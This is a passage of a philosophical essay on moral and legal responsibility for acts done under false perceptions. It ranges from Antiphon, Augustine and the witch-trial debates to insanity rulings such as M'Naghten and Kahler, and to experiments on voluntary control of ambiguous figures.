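A set of model speeches attributed to Antiphon, an Athenian of the fifth century BC, shows how hard it could be to settle even the first element. A young man throws a javelin at a target during practice, and a boy runs into its path and dies. The defence accepts that the javelin hit the boy but argues that he caused his own death by not looking where he was running. The boy's father replies that the two caused it together, and that his son has already been punished for his share. The argument is so strained because people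 believed that a killing, intended or not, caused pollution that required someone's death or banishment, so neither side can simply call the death an accident and propose a milder remedy.

The most useful result for the numbered argument is that people can owe compensation or feel regret for what they did without being to blame for it. Someone who accepts premise 1, which ties moral responsibility to control, can still think that Agamemnon should pay compensation, because somebody has to bear the loss and he caused it. Williams also described a response that people demand of themselves: a person who has done something terrible by mistake regrets having *done* it, while a spectator regrets only that it happened. Heracles would be a strange father if Theseus's explanation had left him feeling like a witness, but his grief does not show that he was to blame.

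Williams went further and denied that there is a single correct way of combining the four elements. He thought that modern ideas of legal responsibility reflect a view about what the state may do to citizens, rather than a discovery of what responsibility is. Differences between cultures do not prove that there is no single correct way, since one culture may be wrong. Williams himself called the automatic link between killing and banishment unjust once the belief in pollution has gone. The plays and speeches show that Athenians argued about that link, but reading them cannot settle the moral question of whether they were right to give it up.

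### Augustine and consent in dreams

Augustine, a North African bishop who wrote his *Confessions* around 400, had given up sex but still had sexual dreams. In book X, chapter 30, he says that the sexual images old habits left in his memory have little strength when he is awake, but in sleep they bring him to pleasure, and even to consent and something very like the act. He asks God whether he is still himself when he sleeps, and where his reason goes.

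Augustine's question about his dreams is difficult for anyone who locates control in assent. The Stoic philosopher in the storm could say that he turned pale before he had agreed to anything, but Augustine's dreamer does agree. Augustine also cannot answer that reason shuts down during sleep, because he says he sometimes remembers his resolution in a dream and refuses. He relies instead on the fact that his conscience is at peace when he wakes. He concludes from the difference between waking and sleeping that he did not do what he dreamed, though he is sorry that it was somehow done in him.

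A peaceful conscience is weak evidence of innocence, since many guilty people have one. Augustine's wording suggests a better argument. If the dream contains only something very like the act, perhaps it also contains only something very like consent, just as a person who dreams of signing a contract has signed nothing. In *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* he argues more directly that the dreamer is innocent. A man who talks about sex when awake has to picture it and does not sin by doing so, and he also does not sin when the same picture becomes so vivid in sleep that he cannot tell it from reality.

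Responsibility for the dreams could still be traced to Augustine's earlier choices, because the images came from habits he had once chosen to indulge. But he treats the dreams as a remaining weakness and asks God to heal it, rather than finding himself guilty of each new dream on those grounds. This suggests that he thought his indirect control over them was limited.

### The women who flew with Diana

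The *Canon Episcopi*, a church text that first appears in a collection Regino of Prüm made around 906, describes women who say they ride on animals at night with the goddess Diana and a great crowd of other women. According to the text, the Devil deceives their minds while their bodies stay where they are. The text compares the experience to dreaming and says that only a fool would think everything he sees in his sleep happens to his body.

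Unlike Augustine's dreamer, these women are at fault, because they go on believing in the ride when they are awake. The text treats this belief as a departure from the faith, since it credits a pagan goddess with powers that belong to God. It also blames those who hear the story and believe it, although they have had no misleading experience. Around a century later, Burchard of Worms, a German bishop who copied the text into his own collection, set a penance of fasting for people who had shared the belief.

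This is close to the Stoic division between appearance and assent, except that the fault begins before the appearance. The text says that the Devil first takes hold of a woman's mind through her lack of faith and only then shows her these scenes, so she is at fault both before the illusion and in accepting it. A woman whose priest had never taught her that Diana was a fiction would have a reasonable defence for accepting it. The text's order that priests preach against the belief is partly an answer to this problem.

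Later writers on witchcraft had to address the canon, because it was part of church law and seemed to imply that witches only dreamed they flew. Heinrich Kramer, in the *Malleus Maleficarum* (1486), argued that it did not rule out real flight. If the flights and meetings could be real, someone who confessed to one might be confessing to a crime.

### Weyer and Bodin on the witches' pact

By the sixteenth century, courts were executing people who had confessed to a pact with the Devil. Johann Weyer, physician to the Duke of Cleves, attacked these trials in *De praestigiis daemonum* (1563), a book on the tricks of demons. He argued that most of the accused were old women with disordered imaginations, which the Devil could easily fill with false scenes, and that they confessed to storms and deaths they had no power to cause. He compared them with melancholic patients, such as those who thought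 they were made of earthenware and avoided other people for fear of breaking.

The pact was the hardest point for Weyer, because it looked like a free act made before any illusion began. He answered that the pact was itself part of the illusion. The devil had tricked the woman about who he was and what he could do, no real exchange had taken place, and such a contract binds nobody. Even if the women had wanted to hurt their neighbours, he argued, courts should not treat the will of a disturbed mind like the settled will of a sane one. He thought that learned magicians who knowingly summoned demons, and poisoners who used actual poison, did deserve punishment.

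Jean Bodin, a French lawyer and political theorist, replied to Weyer in *De la démonomanie des sorciers* (1580) and in a refutation he added to it. He defined a witch as someone who *knowingly* tries to achieve something by diabolical means. By this definition, a sick man who uses a witch's remedy because he believes she is an honest healer is not a witch, since he can fairly plead ignorance. Bodin therefore agreed with Weyer that a deceived person may have an excuse, but denied that the accused women were deceived about whether they were using diabolical means.

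Bodin thought the crime of witchcraft was renouncing God and joining the Devil. He believed that witches also killed people and destroyed crops, but he did not think these harms were necessary for a conviction, so a woman could still be guilty if she had only imagined raising a storm. He also argued that Weyer was wrong to diagnose the women with melancholy, because the medicine of the day held that melancholy was dry and women's bodies were cold and moist. And he asked how people in different countries could confess to such similar things if each had a private delusion.

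The medical objection rests on a theory that nobody now holds. The argument from similar confessions is better, but the confessions could be similar because interrogators asked similar questions, often under torture, and the accused had heard the same stories as everyone else. This also makes the confessions poor evidence of what these women saw or dreamed. Many may have had no strange experience at all. In that case Weyer's diagnosis was also mistaken, though he was right that courts should not burn them.

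Another weakness in Weyer's argument was that he believed in the Devil and in magicians who dealt with him, so he could not rule out that some old woman had knowingly made a pact. He could fairly say only that a court could not tell from a confession whether a woman had made a pact or just imagined it. The dispute is then about what a court should do when it cannot tell. Bodin gave the more dangerous answer, which was that judges should relax the usual standards of proof for witchcraft because it was so hard to detect.

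### Jaynes's obedient heroes

The American psychologist Julian Jaynes drew a much bolder conclusion from Agamemnon's speech. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he proposed that until roughly the end of the second millennium BC people had no inner space in which to consider what to do. When habit was not enough, he argued, the right side of the brain produced a voice, which the left side heard as a god and obeyed. Jaynes took the *Iliad* as a record of such minds. He thought scholars had not gone far enough in suggesting that Agamemnon's act had become alien to his ego, because he believed Agamemnon had no ego.

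If Jaynes was right, these people could not question an appearance or weigh a command. They would be exempt from blame as a group, much as the Stoics thought children were. People would then have learned reflective responsibility fairly late, with the help of language.

A scene in book 1 of the *Iliad* fits poorly with Jaynes's theory that Homeric heroes automatically obeyed hallucinated voices. Athena, whom nobody else can see, stops Achilles from drawing his sword on Agamemnon. Dodds read the scene as a picture of an inner warning, and Jaynes read it as a hallucination. But Athena asks Achilles to hold back *if he will obey*, and promises him gifts later. Achilles replies that it is better to obey, because the gods listen to those who do. He is responding to a reason with a reason of his own, not obeying automatically. Finkelberg adds that Homer's heroes argue with their own *thumos*, or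 spirit, and usually get control of it. Jaynes set aside some passages that conflict with his theory as later additions, which makes the theory harder to test.

A second objection is to the part of Jaynes's argument that relies on Homer's vocabulary, in which he found no words for consciousness or will. The classicist Bruno Snell had already used similar evidence to reach a different conclusion, that early Greeks had no unified idea of the self. Finkelberg reports that scholars no longer regard Snell's account as authoritative, because a different way of describing mental life does not show that the mental life was different. She asks what a stranger would think of us if he took literally everything we say about our hearts, brains and guts.

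The philosopher Ned Block made the related point, in his reviews of Jaynes, that the evidence might show at most that people acquired the *concept* of consciousness, and they could have been conscious before they had it. Daniel Dennett defended Jaynes by saying that some things depend on their concepts, since nobody could have played baseball before anyone had the idea of baseball. Responsibility may partly depend on its concepts too, since a society without the idea of an excuse could hardly have a practice of excusing people. The capacity to act for a reason seems different, and Achilles appears to have it whether or not he has a word for it.

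Jaynes's claim also requires that people could not refuse the voices they heard. Clinical studies of people who hear voices today help assess how plausible that is, and legal records bear on the rest of his claim. He counted Babylon under Hammurabi, who ruled in the eighteenth century BC, among the societies that lived by such voices. Yet under one of Hammurabi's laws, a man who wounds another in a brawl has only to pay the doctor if he swears that he did not strike him knowingly.

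## Court cases in which the accused misperceived the world

Criminal courts today, like Hammurabi's law on brawls, consider what a defendant knew or believed when he acted. Some also ask whether he had good grounds for his belief, but judges seldom ask whether he controlled how things appeared to him.

### Mistakes by people of sound mind

In the 1630s an English householder called Levett got out of bed because a servant thought she had heard thieves. He thrust his rapier into a dark pantry and killed a friend of the servant's who was hiding there. The judges found him not guilty of any crime, because he believed he was facing a burglar and the law allowed a man to kill one.

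Levett had reason to be alarmed, but courts have found it harder to decide cases in which the accused made a sincere but foolish mistake. In *R v Tolson* (1889), English judges cleared a woman of bigamy because she had believed, on reasonable grounds, that her first husband was dead. But in *DPP v Morgan* (1975), the House of Lords reasoned that a man who honestly believes a woman consents to sex lacks the state of mind required for rape, even if his belief is unreasonable. Parliament later rejected this result, and the Sexual Offences Act 2003 requires the belief to be reasonable.

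English law kept the more lenient rule for self-defence and the defence of others. Gladstone Williams punched a man he saw using force on someone else. The man was trying to detain a robber. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction in 1983 and held that a jury must judge such a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, whether or not his belief was reasonable.

Bernhard Goetz, a white man, shot four young black men on the New York subway in 1984 after one of them asked him for five dollars. The state's highest court held in 1986 that a belief in the need for deadly force must be reasonable as well as sincere, although jurors could consider his past experiences. A jury later acquitted Goetz of attempted murder and convicted him of a weapons offence.

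The choice of rule matters for the AskPhilosophers reader's imagined man, who sees an innocent black person as dangerous. Suppose he shoots because he sincerely believes the stranger is about to shoot him. An English jury should acquit him of murder, but a New York jury may convict him. The best argument for the New York rule is that people should check what they think they see as carefully as the situation allows before they kill someone. But a man who fails to check is careless, and a murder conviction puts him in the same class as someone who saw that the stranger was harmless and killed him anyway. Some American states therefore convict people like him of manslaughter instead.

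The English rule also applies only to crime. In 2008 the House of Lords allowed the family of an unarmed man to sue the police over his death, although a jury had acquitted the officer who shot him. The Lords held that in a civil claim, a mistaken belief in the need for self-defence must be reasonable as well as honest. Someone may therefore have to pay for a mistake that does not make him a criminal, as Agamemnon offered compensation while denying that he was to blame.

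### Hadfield's false premises

On 15 May 1800, James Hadfield fired a pistol at George III in the Drury Lane Theatre in London, and the ball passed less than eighteen inches above the king's head. Hadfield, a former soldier, had suffered eight sabre wounds to the head. Moran's *The Origin of Insanity as a Special Verdict* reports that Hadfield told a magistrate he was weary of life and had hoped the crowd would kill him. He had been listening to a cobbler who prophesied that Christ was coming and that there would soon be no more kings.

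At Hadfield's trial for treason, the attorney general, John Mitford, argued that the law excused only people so deranged that they did not know what they were doing. Hadfield had bought a pistol, found a good position in the theatre and understood that he would forfeit his life. Mitford relied on the trial of Edward Arnold in the 1720s. Arnold had shot Lord Onslow, who he thought had bewitched him, and the judge told the jury that a madman could be excused only if he understood no more than an infant or a wild beast. The jury found Arnold guilty.

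Hadfield's barrister, Thomas Erskine, accepted nearly all of Mitford's evidence. He replied that no madness had ever involved a total loss of memory and understanding. Many mad people, he said, reason with great skill, but from false premises that even the clearest evidence cannot shake. He thought delusion without frenzy was the true mark of insanity, but that it excused a crime only if the crime was the immediate product of the delusion. In his view, someone with a violent temper who acted on real circumstances was responsible for what he did.

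Erskine also attacked the idea that anyone who can tell good from evil is responsible. He imagined a lunatic who kills a man but believes he is maliciously smashing a potter's vessel that belongs to someone else. The lunatic can tell good from evil, since he knows it is wrong to destroy other people's belongings, but he doesn't know that he is killing anyone.

The example shows that a general grasp of right and wrong is not enough for guilt. It gives less support to Hadfield's defense, because he knew he was shooting at a man and knew which man it was. Erskine therefore needed the broader claim about premises that no evidence can shake. That claim resembles the reasons-responsiveness test, but it leaves open whether someone with a fixed false belief can still respond to other reasons, such as the reason not to kill. The jury acquitted Hadfield without having to decide that question.

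### The judges' answers in M'Naghten's case

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the prime minister, Robert Peel. He probably mistook Drummond for Peel. That mistake would not have excused him, since shooting Peel would also have been murder. Medical witnesses testified that he had delusions that took away his self-control and, in matters connected with them, his sense of right and wrong. The jury found him not guilty on the ground of insanity.

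The M'Naghten verdict caused such concern in Parliament that the House of Lords put five general questions to the country's senior judges. Courts across the English-speaking world later adopted the judges' answers, which are recorded in *M'Naghten's Case*. The best-known answer sets a general test for the insanity defense. The defendant must, because of a defect of reason from disease of the mind, either not have known "the nature and quality of the act he was doing" or not have known that it was wrong.

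Another answer deals directly with false appearances. The Lords had asked whether a person who commits an offence because of an insane delusion about existing facts is excused. The judges replied that it depends on the delusion. If the person has only a partial delusion and is "not in other respects insane", a court must treat him as if the facts he imagined were real. They gave two examples:

- A man imagines that someone is trying to kill him, and kills that person in what he takes to be self-defence. He would escape punishment.
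- A man imagines that someone has seriously injured his character and fortune, and kills that person in revenge. He would be liable to punishment.

A court applies the rule by judging the act under ordinary law as if the imagined facts were real. Levett's judges had done much the same for a sane man. The two men in the examples are equally mistaken and, as far as anyone can tell, have equally little control over their delusions. The judges clear one and convict the other because the law accepts self-defence, but not revenge, as a justification for killing. They evidently do not regard lack of control over how things appear as an excuse in itself.

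Under the rule, Heracles, who thought he was killing an enemy's children, would be liable for murder. That is hard to accept, since his madness also caused his wish to kill.

### Sane reasoning inside an insane perception

Critics object that the partial-delusion rule requires a deluded person to reason sanely about his delusions, as if the illness had altered only his beliefs about the facts. M'Naghten complained that the Tories, Peel's party, were persecuting him. If they really had been, he would have had a grievance but no right to shoot anyone, so the rule, which arose from his trial, might well have convicted him. Yet his doctors had testified that the delusion also destroyed his moral sense about his supposed persecutors.

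The objection is as old as the rule. On 11 March 1843, The Spectator published an argument, based on Erskine and the medical writer Isaac Ray, that a man may be deluded on one point and sane on all others, and that he is no more answerable for an act committed under that delusion than if all his faculties were deranged.

A defender of the rule can point out that the judges limited it to people who are not otherwise insane, and left everyone else to the general test. This helps only if a court can tell the two groups apart. Testimony that a man talks sensibly about the weather and the price of bread does not show that he can think sensibly about the neighbour he believes is poisoning him. But some patients do reason well from delusional premises. In their discussion of circumscribed delusions, Murphy and Washington stress that one can tell little about a person's agency from a diagnosis alone.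 It depends on which symptoms he has and how they affect him in a particular situation. One man who imagines an insult may still see that revenge is wrong, while another may be unable to think about anything else.

The rule seems fair only if the deluded man could have calmed down or gone to a lawyer, as courts assume when they punish people who avenge real injuries. If he could have, it would be strange to excuse him because his injury was imaginary. But a court has to find out whether he could have, and the rule lets it assume so without checking.

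One judge, William Maule, did not join the others. He complained that he had heard no argument on the questions and feared that abstract answers would hamper later trials. In his view, an unsound mind excused a person only if it made him incapable of knowing right from wrong. He applied this test to every version of the problem, with no special rule for partial delusion. His answer is less exact than the majority's, but it does not require courts to assume that the illness affected only the person's beliefs about the facts.

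### Commands from God

An accused person may correctly perceive whom he is attacking but hear a voice ordering him to do it. The partial-delusion rule works poorly in such cases, because a court would have to ask what the law would be if, for example, God really had ordered the killing.

In 1913 Hans Schmidt confessed to cutting the throat of Anna Aumuller, whose dismembered body had turned up in the Hudson River. He told doctors that he had heard the voice of God telling him to kill her as a sacrifice. The trial judge instructed the jury that even if Schmidt sincerely believed this, he was guilty if he knew that New York law forbade the killing. The jury thought he was faking and convicted him of murder.

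In *People v. Schmidt*, Cardozo (1915) held for New York's highest court that the instruction was mistaken. He described a devoted mother who kills her baby under an insane delusion that God has appeared to her and ordered the sacrifice. She knows what she is doing and that the law condemns it, but Cardozo thought it "a mockery" to say that she knows it is wrong. In a case like hers, "wrong" therefore has to mean morally wrong.

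Cardozo then had to explain why the M'Naghten judges would have punished someone who knew he was breaking the law but killed under a delusion in order to right a grievance or benefit the public. He answered that a person can believe he has been injured and still know that murder is wrong, whereas someone who believes that God has commanded a killing cannot think it wrong to obey. The distinction seems sound for grievances but is weaker for public benefits, because a man who thinks one death will save the human race may be as sure that he is right as the mother in Cardozo's example.

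Cardozo refused to extend the excuse to everyone with unusual moral views. An anarchist who thinks all government is wrong and a member of a sect that requires human sacrifice both remain responsible, because their beliefs don't come from disease. Their consciences may be as clear as the mother's, and if they grew up among believers, they may have had little control over their views. Premise 1 of the numbered argument limits responsibility to what an agent controls, so it offers no obvious reason to excuse the mother but not them. A better reason for the distinction is that other people can argue with the anarchist, and he may change his mind.

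But Schmidt later said in an affidavit that he had never heard any voice. He claimed that Aumuller had died during an illegal abortion and that he had feigned madness to protect the others involved, expecting a short stay in an asylum. Cardozo ruled that a man who admitted inventing his delusion could not complain that the judge had misdescribed the law on delusions, and the court upheld the conviction.

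In *R v Keal* (2022), a man who had attacked members of his family said that the devil had told him to. The English Court of Appeal upheld his convictions. It held that a defendant who relies on the "wrongness" part of the M'Naghten insanity test must show both that he did not know his act was illegal and that he did not know it was wrong by ordinary moral standards. Feeling that he had no choice was not enough. Someone who thinks the devil is commanding him may well know that the act is evil. His best defence would be that he could not resist, but English insanity law does not recognise that defence. Clinical studies also show that many people who hear commanding voices do not obey them.

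### Two killers and a dog

James Kahler shot his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two daughters in Kansas in 2009. He knew who they were. His lawyers argued that severe depression had prevented him from forming the intent to kill, and that Kansas had unconstitutionally abolished the insanity defence. In March 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three.

Breyer (2020), dissenting in *Kahler v. Kansas*, compared two imaginary prosecutions. In the first, a man shoots someone because severe mental illness makes him think the victim is a dog. In the second, an equally ill man knows his victim is a person but thinks a dog has ordered him to kill. Breyer wrote that the traditional insanity defence would clear both men, but that Kansas could convict the second.

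Since 1995 Kansas has allowed evidence of mental illness at trial only to show that the defendant lacked the mental state that the offence requires. Murder requires an intention to kill a human being. A man who shot a person he believed was a dog did not have that intention. A man who intended to kill a person because of a delusion did have it, and Kansas law does not acquit him because of the delusion. Writing for the majority in *Kahler v. Kansas*, Kagan said the state had not ignored such people, because they can use any evidence of illness at sentencing to seek a lighter punishment or a place in a mental hospital. Kansas treats a delusion of this kind as lessening the blame without removing it. Kagan concluded that the Constitution allows the state to make that choice, without saying that the choice was right.

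Breyer objected that leniency at sentencing depends on the judge's discretion, and that the defendant still bears the stigma of a conviction. He also thought intention a poor test of responsibility, because a lion that stalks its prey acts intentionally but commits no crime. This is a good point, and it resembles the thermostat objection to control theory. Judges in the eighteenth century sometimes asked juries directly about moral agency. In 1787, one asked a jury whether the prisoner "was not a moral agent, capable of discerning between good and evil".

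Breyer's two defendants differ morally, although he could find no difference, but this may not support Kansas's position. The man who thinks he is shooting a dog has an excuse that would also serve a sane hunter in fog, and he may be as responsive to moral reasons as anyone. The man who obeys the dog has no such excuse, because a dog's order would not justify killing even if it were real. He can escape blame only if his illness kept him from understanding that the killing was wrong, or perhaps from acting on that understanding. The first man therefore has an excuse for one act, while the second needs at least a temporary exemption. Breyer assumed that a man who believes a dog ordered him to kill is ill enough to qualify, which is plausible, but the delusion alone does not establish it.

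Kansas law therefore recognises the excuse but does not allow the exemption at trial. Verdict's *What Happened in Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) concludes that the state abolished the insanity defence altogether. That conclusion seems fair in practice, because the first kind of case is very rare. Breyer cited legal scholars and a congressional report for the claim that mental illness usually changes why people form an intention and seldom prevents them from forming one. He counted 45 states that still consider whether a mentally ill defendant was blameworthy.

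### Verdicts that protect the public

A verdict does not always show whether the court thought the defendant blameworthy. Cardozo recalled that medieval English courts did not acquit madmen who killed. Instead, a jury found that the man was mad, and the king pardoned him. People who killed by accident or in self-defence also needed a pardon, so the lack of an acquittal showed little about blame.

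Hadfield's verdict is also hard to interpret. Moran argues that Hadfield was acquitted because he had shot at a king. The law gave people accused of treason a lawyer who could address the jury, while defendants in ordinary felony trials had to speak for themselves. Moran thinks Hadfield would probably have hanged within a week if he had shot at a private citizen. After the acquittal, the authorities doubted whether they could keep him locked up, since a defendant acquitted as insane was entitled to release. Parliament hurriedly passed the Criminal Lunatics Act 1800, which allowed the government to hold him for the rest of his life. From then on, a jury could find a defendant not guilty by reason of insanity knowing that he would not go free.

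The same concern applies to the judges' first M'Naghten example, the man who kills in imagined self-defence. In *R v Oye* (2013), a man attacked police officers because he believed they were agents of evil spirits. His lawyers argued that the jury should judge him by what he believed, as in Williams's case. The English Court of Appeal held that an insane delusion could not make his force reasonable. One reason was that otherwise the most deluded attackers would be the most likely to win a complete acquittal, and courts would have no power to protect the public from them. The court replaced his convictions with verdicts of not guilty by reason of insanity.

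Williams and Oye both honestly misperceived their situations. Their verdicts differed partly because of a prediction about what each might do next. Such a prediction may justify confining someone, but it is not evidence about whether he was a moral agent when he acted.

Even the reasons for an old verdict can be unclear. Kagan and Breyer both quoted the judge at Arnold's trial, who told the jurors that a man deprived of his reason, "and consequently of his intention", cannot be guilty. Kagan took this to mean that insanity matters because it prevents intention. Breyer replied that Arnold had plainly intended to shoot, and that the judge went on to ask whether Arnold could distinguish good from evil. The judges' written reasons are more useful than the verdicts because they contain arguments that readers can test.

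### Drugs, seizures and neglected treatment

Courts are much less forgiving when the defendant helped to cause his own misperception. In *R v Lipman* (1970), a man who had taken LSD killed a young woman while believing that he was fighting snakes at the centre of the earth. If the court had treated the imagined facts as real, he would have committed no crime. He was not guilty of murder, because he had not intended to harm anyone, but the court upheld his conviction for manslaughter.

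This is a legal form of tracing, since the court relied on his choice to take the drug. But someone can choose to take LSD without choosing to risk killing anyone, or even knowing of the risk. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords defended the general approach by treating getting drunk or drugged as reckless enough for offences such as assault. It openly cited the need to protect the public from drunken violence. That may be a good reason for the rule, but it does not show that each such defendant deserves blame for the particular harm.

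Other decisions tie blame more closely to what the person could foresee. In 1984 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had started a fire after taking several of his former partner's Valium tablets to calm himself. Because Valium is a sedative, the court said, the jury should have considered whether he was reckless to take it. Canada's Supreme Court went further in *R v Brown* (2022). Matthew Brown had taken magic mushrooms, lost touch with reality and attacked a woman in her home. The court struck down a law that made people in such a state guilty of violent offences whether or not they could have foreseen losing control. Within weeks Parliament passed a replacement that requires prosecutors to show that the person was seriously negligent in taking the substance, given the foreseeable risk of a violent loss of control.

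A misperception may outlast the drug that caused it. In *R v Taj* (2018), a man attacked a motorist whose van had broken down because he believed the motorist was a terrorist. He was no longer drunk or drugged, but earlier drinking and drug use had left him paranoid. The Court of Appeal ruled that his mistake was still attributable to intoxication, so he could not rely on it for self-defence. The longer such a condition lasts, the more it resembles an ordinary illness, and the weaker the case for attributing each new misperception to the person's earlier choice to drink or take drugs.

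Emil Decina knew he had epilepsy when he drove alone through Buffalo, New York, in 1955. He had a seizure, and his car killed four children. In 1956 New York's highest court held that the state could prosecute him, because he had knowingly taken the risk of driving. The tracing is more exact here than in Lipman's case, because setting off was itself the dangerous act and Decina was fully conscious when he did it. The court therefore did not have to blame him for anything his body did during the seizure. A driver who had her first seizure at the wheel would have an excuse. So would the nurse who hallucinates the name on a vial, unless she had gone to work knowing she was likely to hallucinate.

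People who stop treatment for psychosis seem to resemble Decina in some respects. Murphy and Washington note that illness excuses people from some duties but can impose others, such as a duty to try to get well. A man who has attacked someone during one episode, and whose doctor has told him what may happen if he stops taking his medicine, has had a warning that Agave never had. But a driver with epilepsy can think clearly about her condition between seizures. Psychosis may make a patient believe that he was never ill, or that the tablets are poison, before he decides to stop taking them. A court would then be tracing his responsibility to a decision that already rested on a false appearance. It may also be unclear whether the medicine would have prevented that appearance if he had kept taking it.

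## Experiments and clinical studies of how far people control what they perceive

Psychologists have measured how far people can control what they perceive in a few kinds of cases, including drawings that can be seen in two ways, objects glimpsed for a fraction of a second, and voices that nobody else hears. Their results bear on premise 3 of the numbered argument, that agents do not control how things appear to them. If the premise covers only how things appear given the state of the world and the senses, it implies that someone who looks steadily at an unchanging picture cannot change what she sees by trying.

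### Pictures with two appearances

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube. Viewers see it flip every few seconds between a view from above and a view from below, although the drawing stays the same. Similar flips occur in binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows a different image to each eye, such as a house to one and a face to the other. The viewer mostly sees one image at a time.

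In *Voluntary control and the dynamics of perceptual bi-stability*, van Ee, van Dam and Brouwer (2005) tested how far six people could influence the flips in four displays. The first was the Necker cube, and the second was the house and face. The third showed each eye a set of lines at right angles to the other eye's set. The fourth was a grid whose perspective made one side look nearer, while the difference between the two eyes' images made the other side look nearer. Each person first watched a display normally, then tried to hold one view for three minutes and the other for another three, and finally tried to switch as often as possible. They pressed a key whenever the view changed. The researchers also included stretches with only one possible view, to catch anyone pressing keys at random.

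The table gives the average percentage of the time for which people saw one of the two views.

| Display | Watching normally | Trying to hold this view | Trying to hold the other view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted grid | 50.7 | 72.2 | 31.1 |
| Necker cube | 46.4 | 64.1 | 26.3 |
| House and face | 51.0 | 63.3 | 37.9 |
| Crossed lines | 49.6 | 56.9 | 42.0 |

The three figures in each row differ because people could shift the balance in every display by trying, but nobody could stop the flips altogether. On average, people trying to see the cube from below still saw it from above more than a third of the time. When people tried to switch quickly, the slanted grid flipped about twice as often as usual.

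Individual results varied widely around the averages. One viewer raised his share of time seeing the house from 54 to 80 per cent by trying to hold that view. Another's share went from 51.4 to 50.8 per cent, so his effort apparently had no effect. *Long-Range Temporal Correlations in Alpha Oscillations Stabilize Perception of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli* describes a similar spread with an ambiguous moving display. Its participants reported an average of 12 switches when they tried to hold a view, 20 when they simply watched and 34 when they tried to switch, but the standard deviation for the last figure was over 26.

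Ming Meng and Frank Tong (2004) had found the same order of difficulty. According to van Ee and colleagues, trying to hold a view lengthened it for Meng and Tong's viewers by 5 per cent for crossed lines, 12 per cent for a house and face, and 38 per cent for the Necker cube. Van Ee's own viewers managed about 35 per cent for the house and face. Meng and Tong had used larger pictures and let viewers report a blend of the house and face. When van Ee's team did the same, the effect of trying fell to about 18 per cent. How much control people have therefore depends partly on details such as picture size.

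### Why rivalry between the eyes is harder to control

All the lines of a Necker cube stay visible whichever way it appears, so a viewer can attend to a different corner and try to see it as the front. In binocular rivalry, by contrast, one of the two images disappears from awareness. *Willpower and Conscious Percept* (Hugrass and Crewther, 2012) describes a common explanation of how this limits the viewer's control. On this account, cells that respond to the visible image suppress those that respond to the hidden one. Attention cannot reach the suppressed cells, so it can only strengthen the visible image, much as an increase in contrast would. But strongly driven cells also tire sooner, so trying to keep one image in view eventually helps the other replace it.

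On this explanation, people can prolong an image in rivalry but cannot call up the hidden one. Hugrass and Crewther tested whether people could call up the hidden image when the images moved. They showed red stripes drifting one way to one eye and green stripes drifting the other way to the other eye, and played a tone every few seconds to tell the viewer which colour to see. People's eyes involuntarily follow moving stripes, so the researchers could check the viewers' reports against the direction their eyes moved. Viewers could usually switch to the hidden stripes on command and keep seeing them until the next tone. They had little such control over stationary stripes.

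The main results come from only four people, which is too few to show how common the ability is, but they count against the claim that nobody can change an appearance at will. The eye movements make it hard to dismiss the results as wishful reporting. In a further test, one observer, whose initials match the first author's, heard a tone, silently counted up to three seconds and then switched, which suggests that the tone did not trigger the change by itself.

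Van Ee and colleagues asked whether "control" is the right word for their results, since people often cannot choose when their perception flips. They note that we would not normally say someone controls her heartbeat, although she can speed it up for a while. But many people cannot move both hands independently in certain patterns, and nobody concludes that they have no control over their hands.

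It is also unclear how people hold one view of the cube, though they can do so without moving their eyes. According to the review *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception*, voluntary control, intention and selective attention largely overlap. If viewers hold a view by shifting attention from one corner to another, their control over how the cube looks is indirect, even though it takes only a moment.

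These viewers controlled only which of two appearances they saw in a picture that supports both. None of them could see the cube as a sphere, so the restricted premise still holds for most of what people see in good light.

People are unlikely to look for a second way of seeing something unless they suspect there is one. Irvin Rock and Kathleen Mitchener reported in 1992 that many people never saw an ambiguous figure reverse when nobody had told them it could. A guard may therefore be able to see a dark object in a stranger's hand as a phone and still have no reason to try.

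### Whether beliefs alter seeing

Siegel and Prettyman assume that a person's outlook can affect how things look to her without any effort on her part. Many published psychology experiments seem to support this assumption. For example, people judged a hill to be steeper when they wore a heavy backpack, and a room to be darker after recalling doing something unethical.

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this research in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) and concluded that none of it established that cognition affects perception. They listed six common mistakes. Researchers may look only for results that confirm the theory, or treat a change in judgement as a change in seeing. Participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. The pictures being compared may differ in simple ways, such as in their lighting. The effect may also come from attention, or from memory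 and recognition.

The backpack experiments illustrate the third mistake. Frank Durgin and colleagues (2009) told some participants that the backpack held equipment for monitoring their muscles, which gave them an innocent reason for wearing it. These participants did not judge the hill to be steeper.

Firestone and Scholl's own test is based on a mistake people once made about El Greco, who painted elongated figures. Some suggested that an eye defect stretched everything he saw. But it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the distortions would have cancelled out and he would have painted figures of normal shape. In the original study of the dark room, participants rated its brightness on a numbered scale. Firestone and Scholl asked people to choose a matching patch of grey instead. If guilt made the whole scene look darker, it would darken the patches too, and the effect should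 vanish. The effect persisted, which suggests that recalling a misdeed changed people's answers rather than their sight.

Researchers still dispute whether a face's race affects how dark it looks, a case closer to racial bias. Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) found that people judged a black face to be darker than a white face of the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two pictures until many viewers reported no difference in race, and these viewers still judged one face to be darker. They concluded that some simpler difference between the pictures explained the result. Lewis Baker and Levin replied that the question about race had been too insensitive, because viewers who had to choose could often tell which blurred face was which.

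Many of the commentaries published with the review objected to how it treated attention. Gary Lupyan argued that attention is one way knowledge changes what people see, so researchers cannot dismiss its effects as uninteresting. Marisa Carrasco's experiments had already indicated that a patch of stripes looks higher in contrast when a person attends to it. Firestone and Scholl likened attention to turning one's eyes, which changes the visual system's input but not how the system works.

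This last disagreement matters less for responsibility than for the theory of vision. On either view, what a person cares about affects what she attends to, which affects how a scene looks to her, and she has some control over her attention. The distinction between seeing and judging matters more for responsibility. If Firestone and Scholl are right, a prejudiced man's beliefs do not affect what he sees, so correcting them would not change it. But he also could not use his perception as an excuse, because he would see the same stranger that everyone else sees. His mistake would be in what he concludes, which the Stoics thought people can control.

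### Mistaking a tool for a gun

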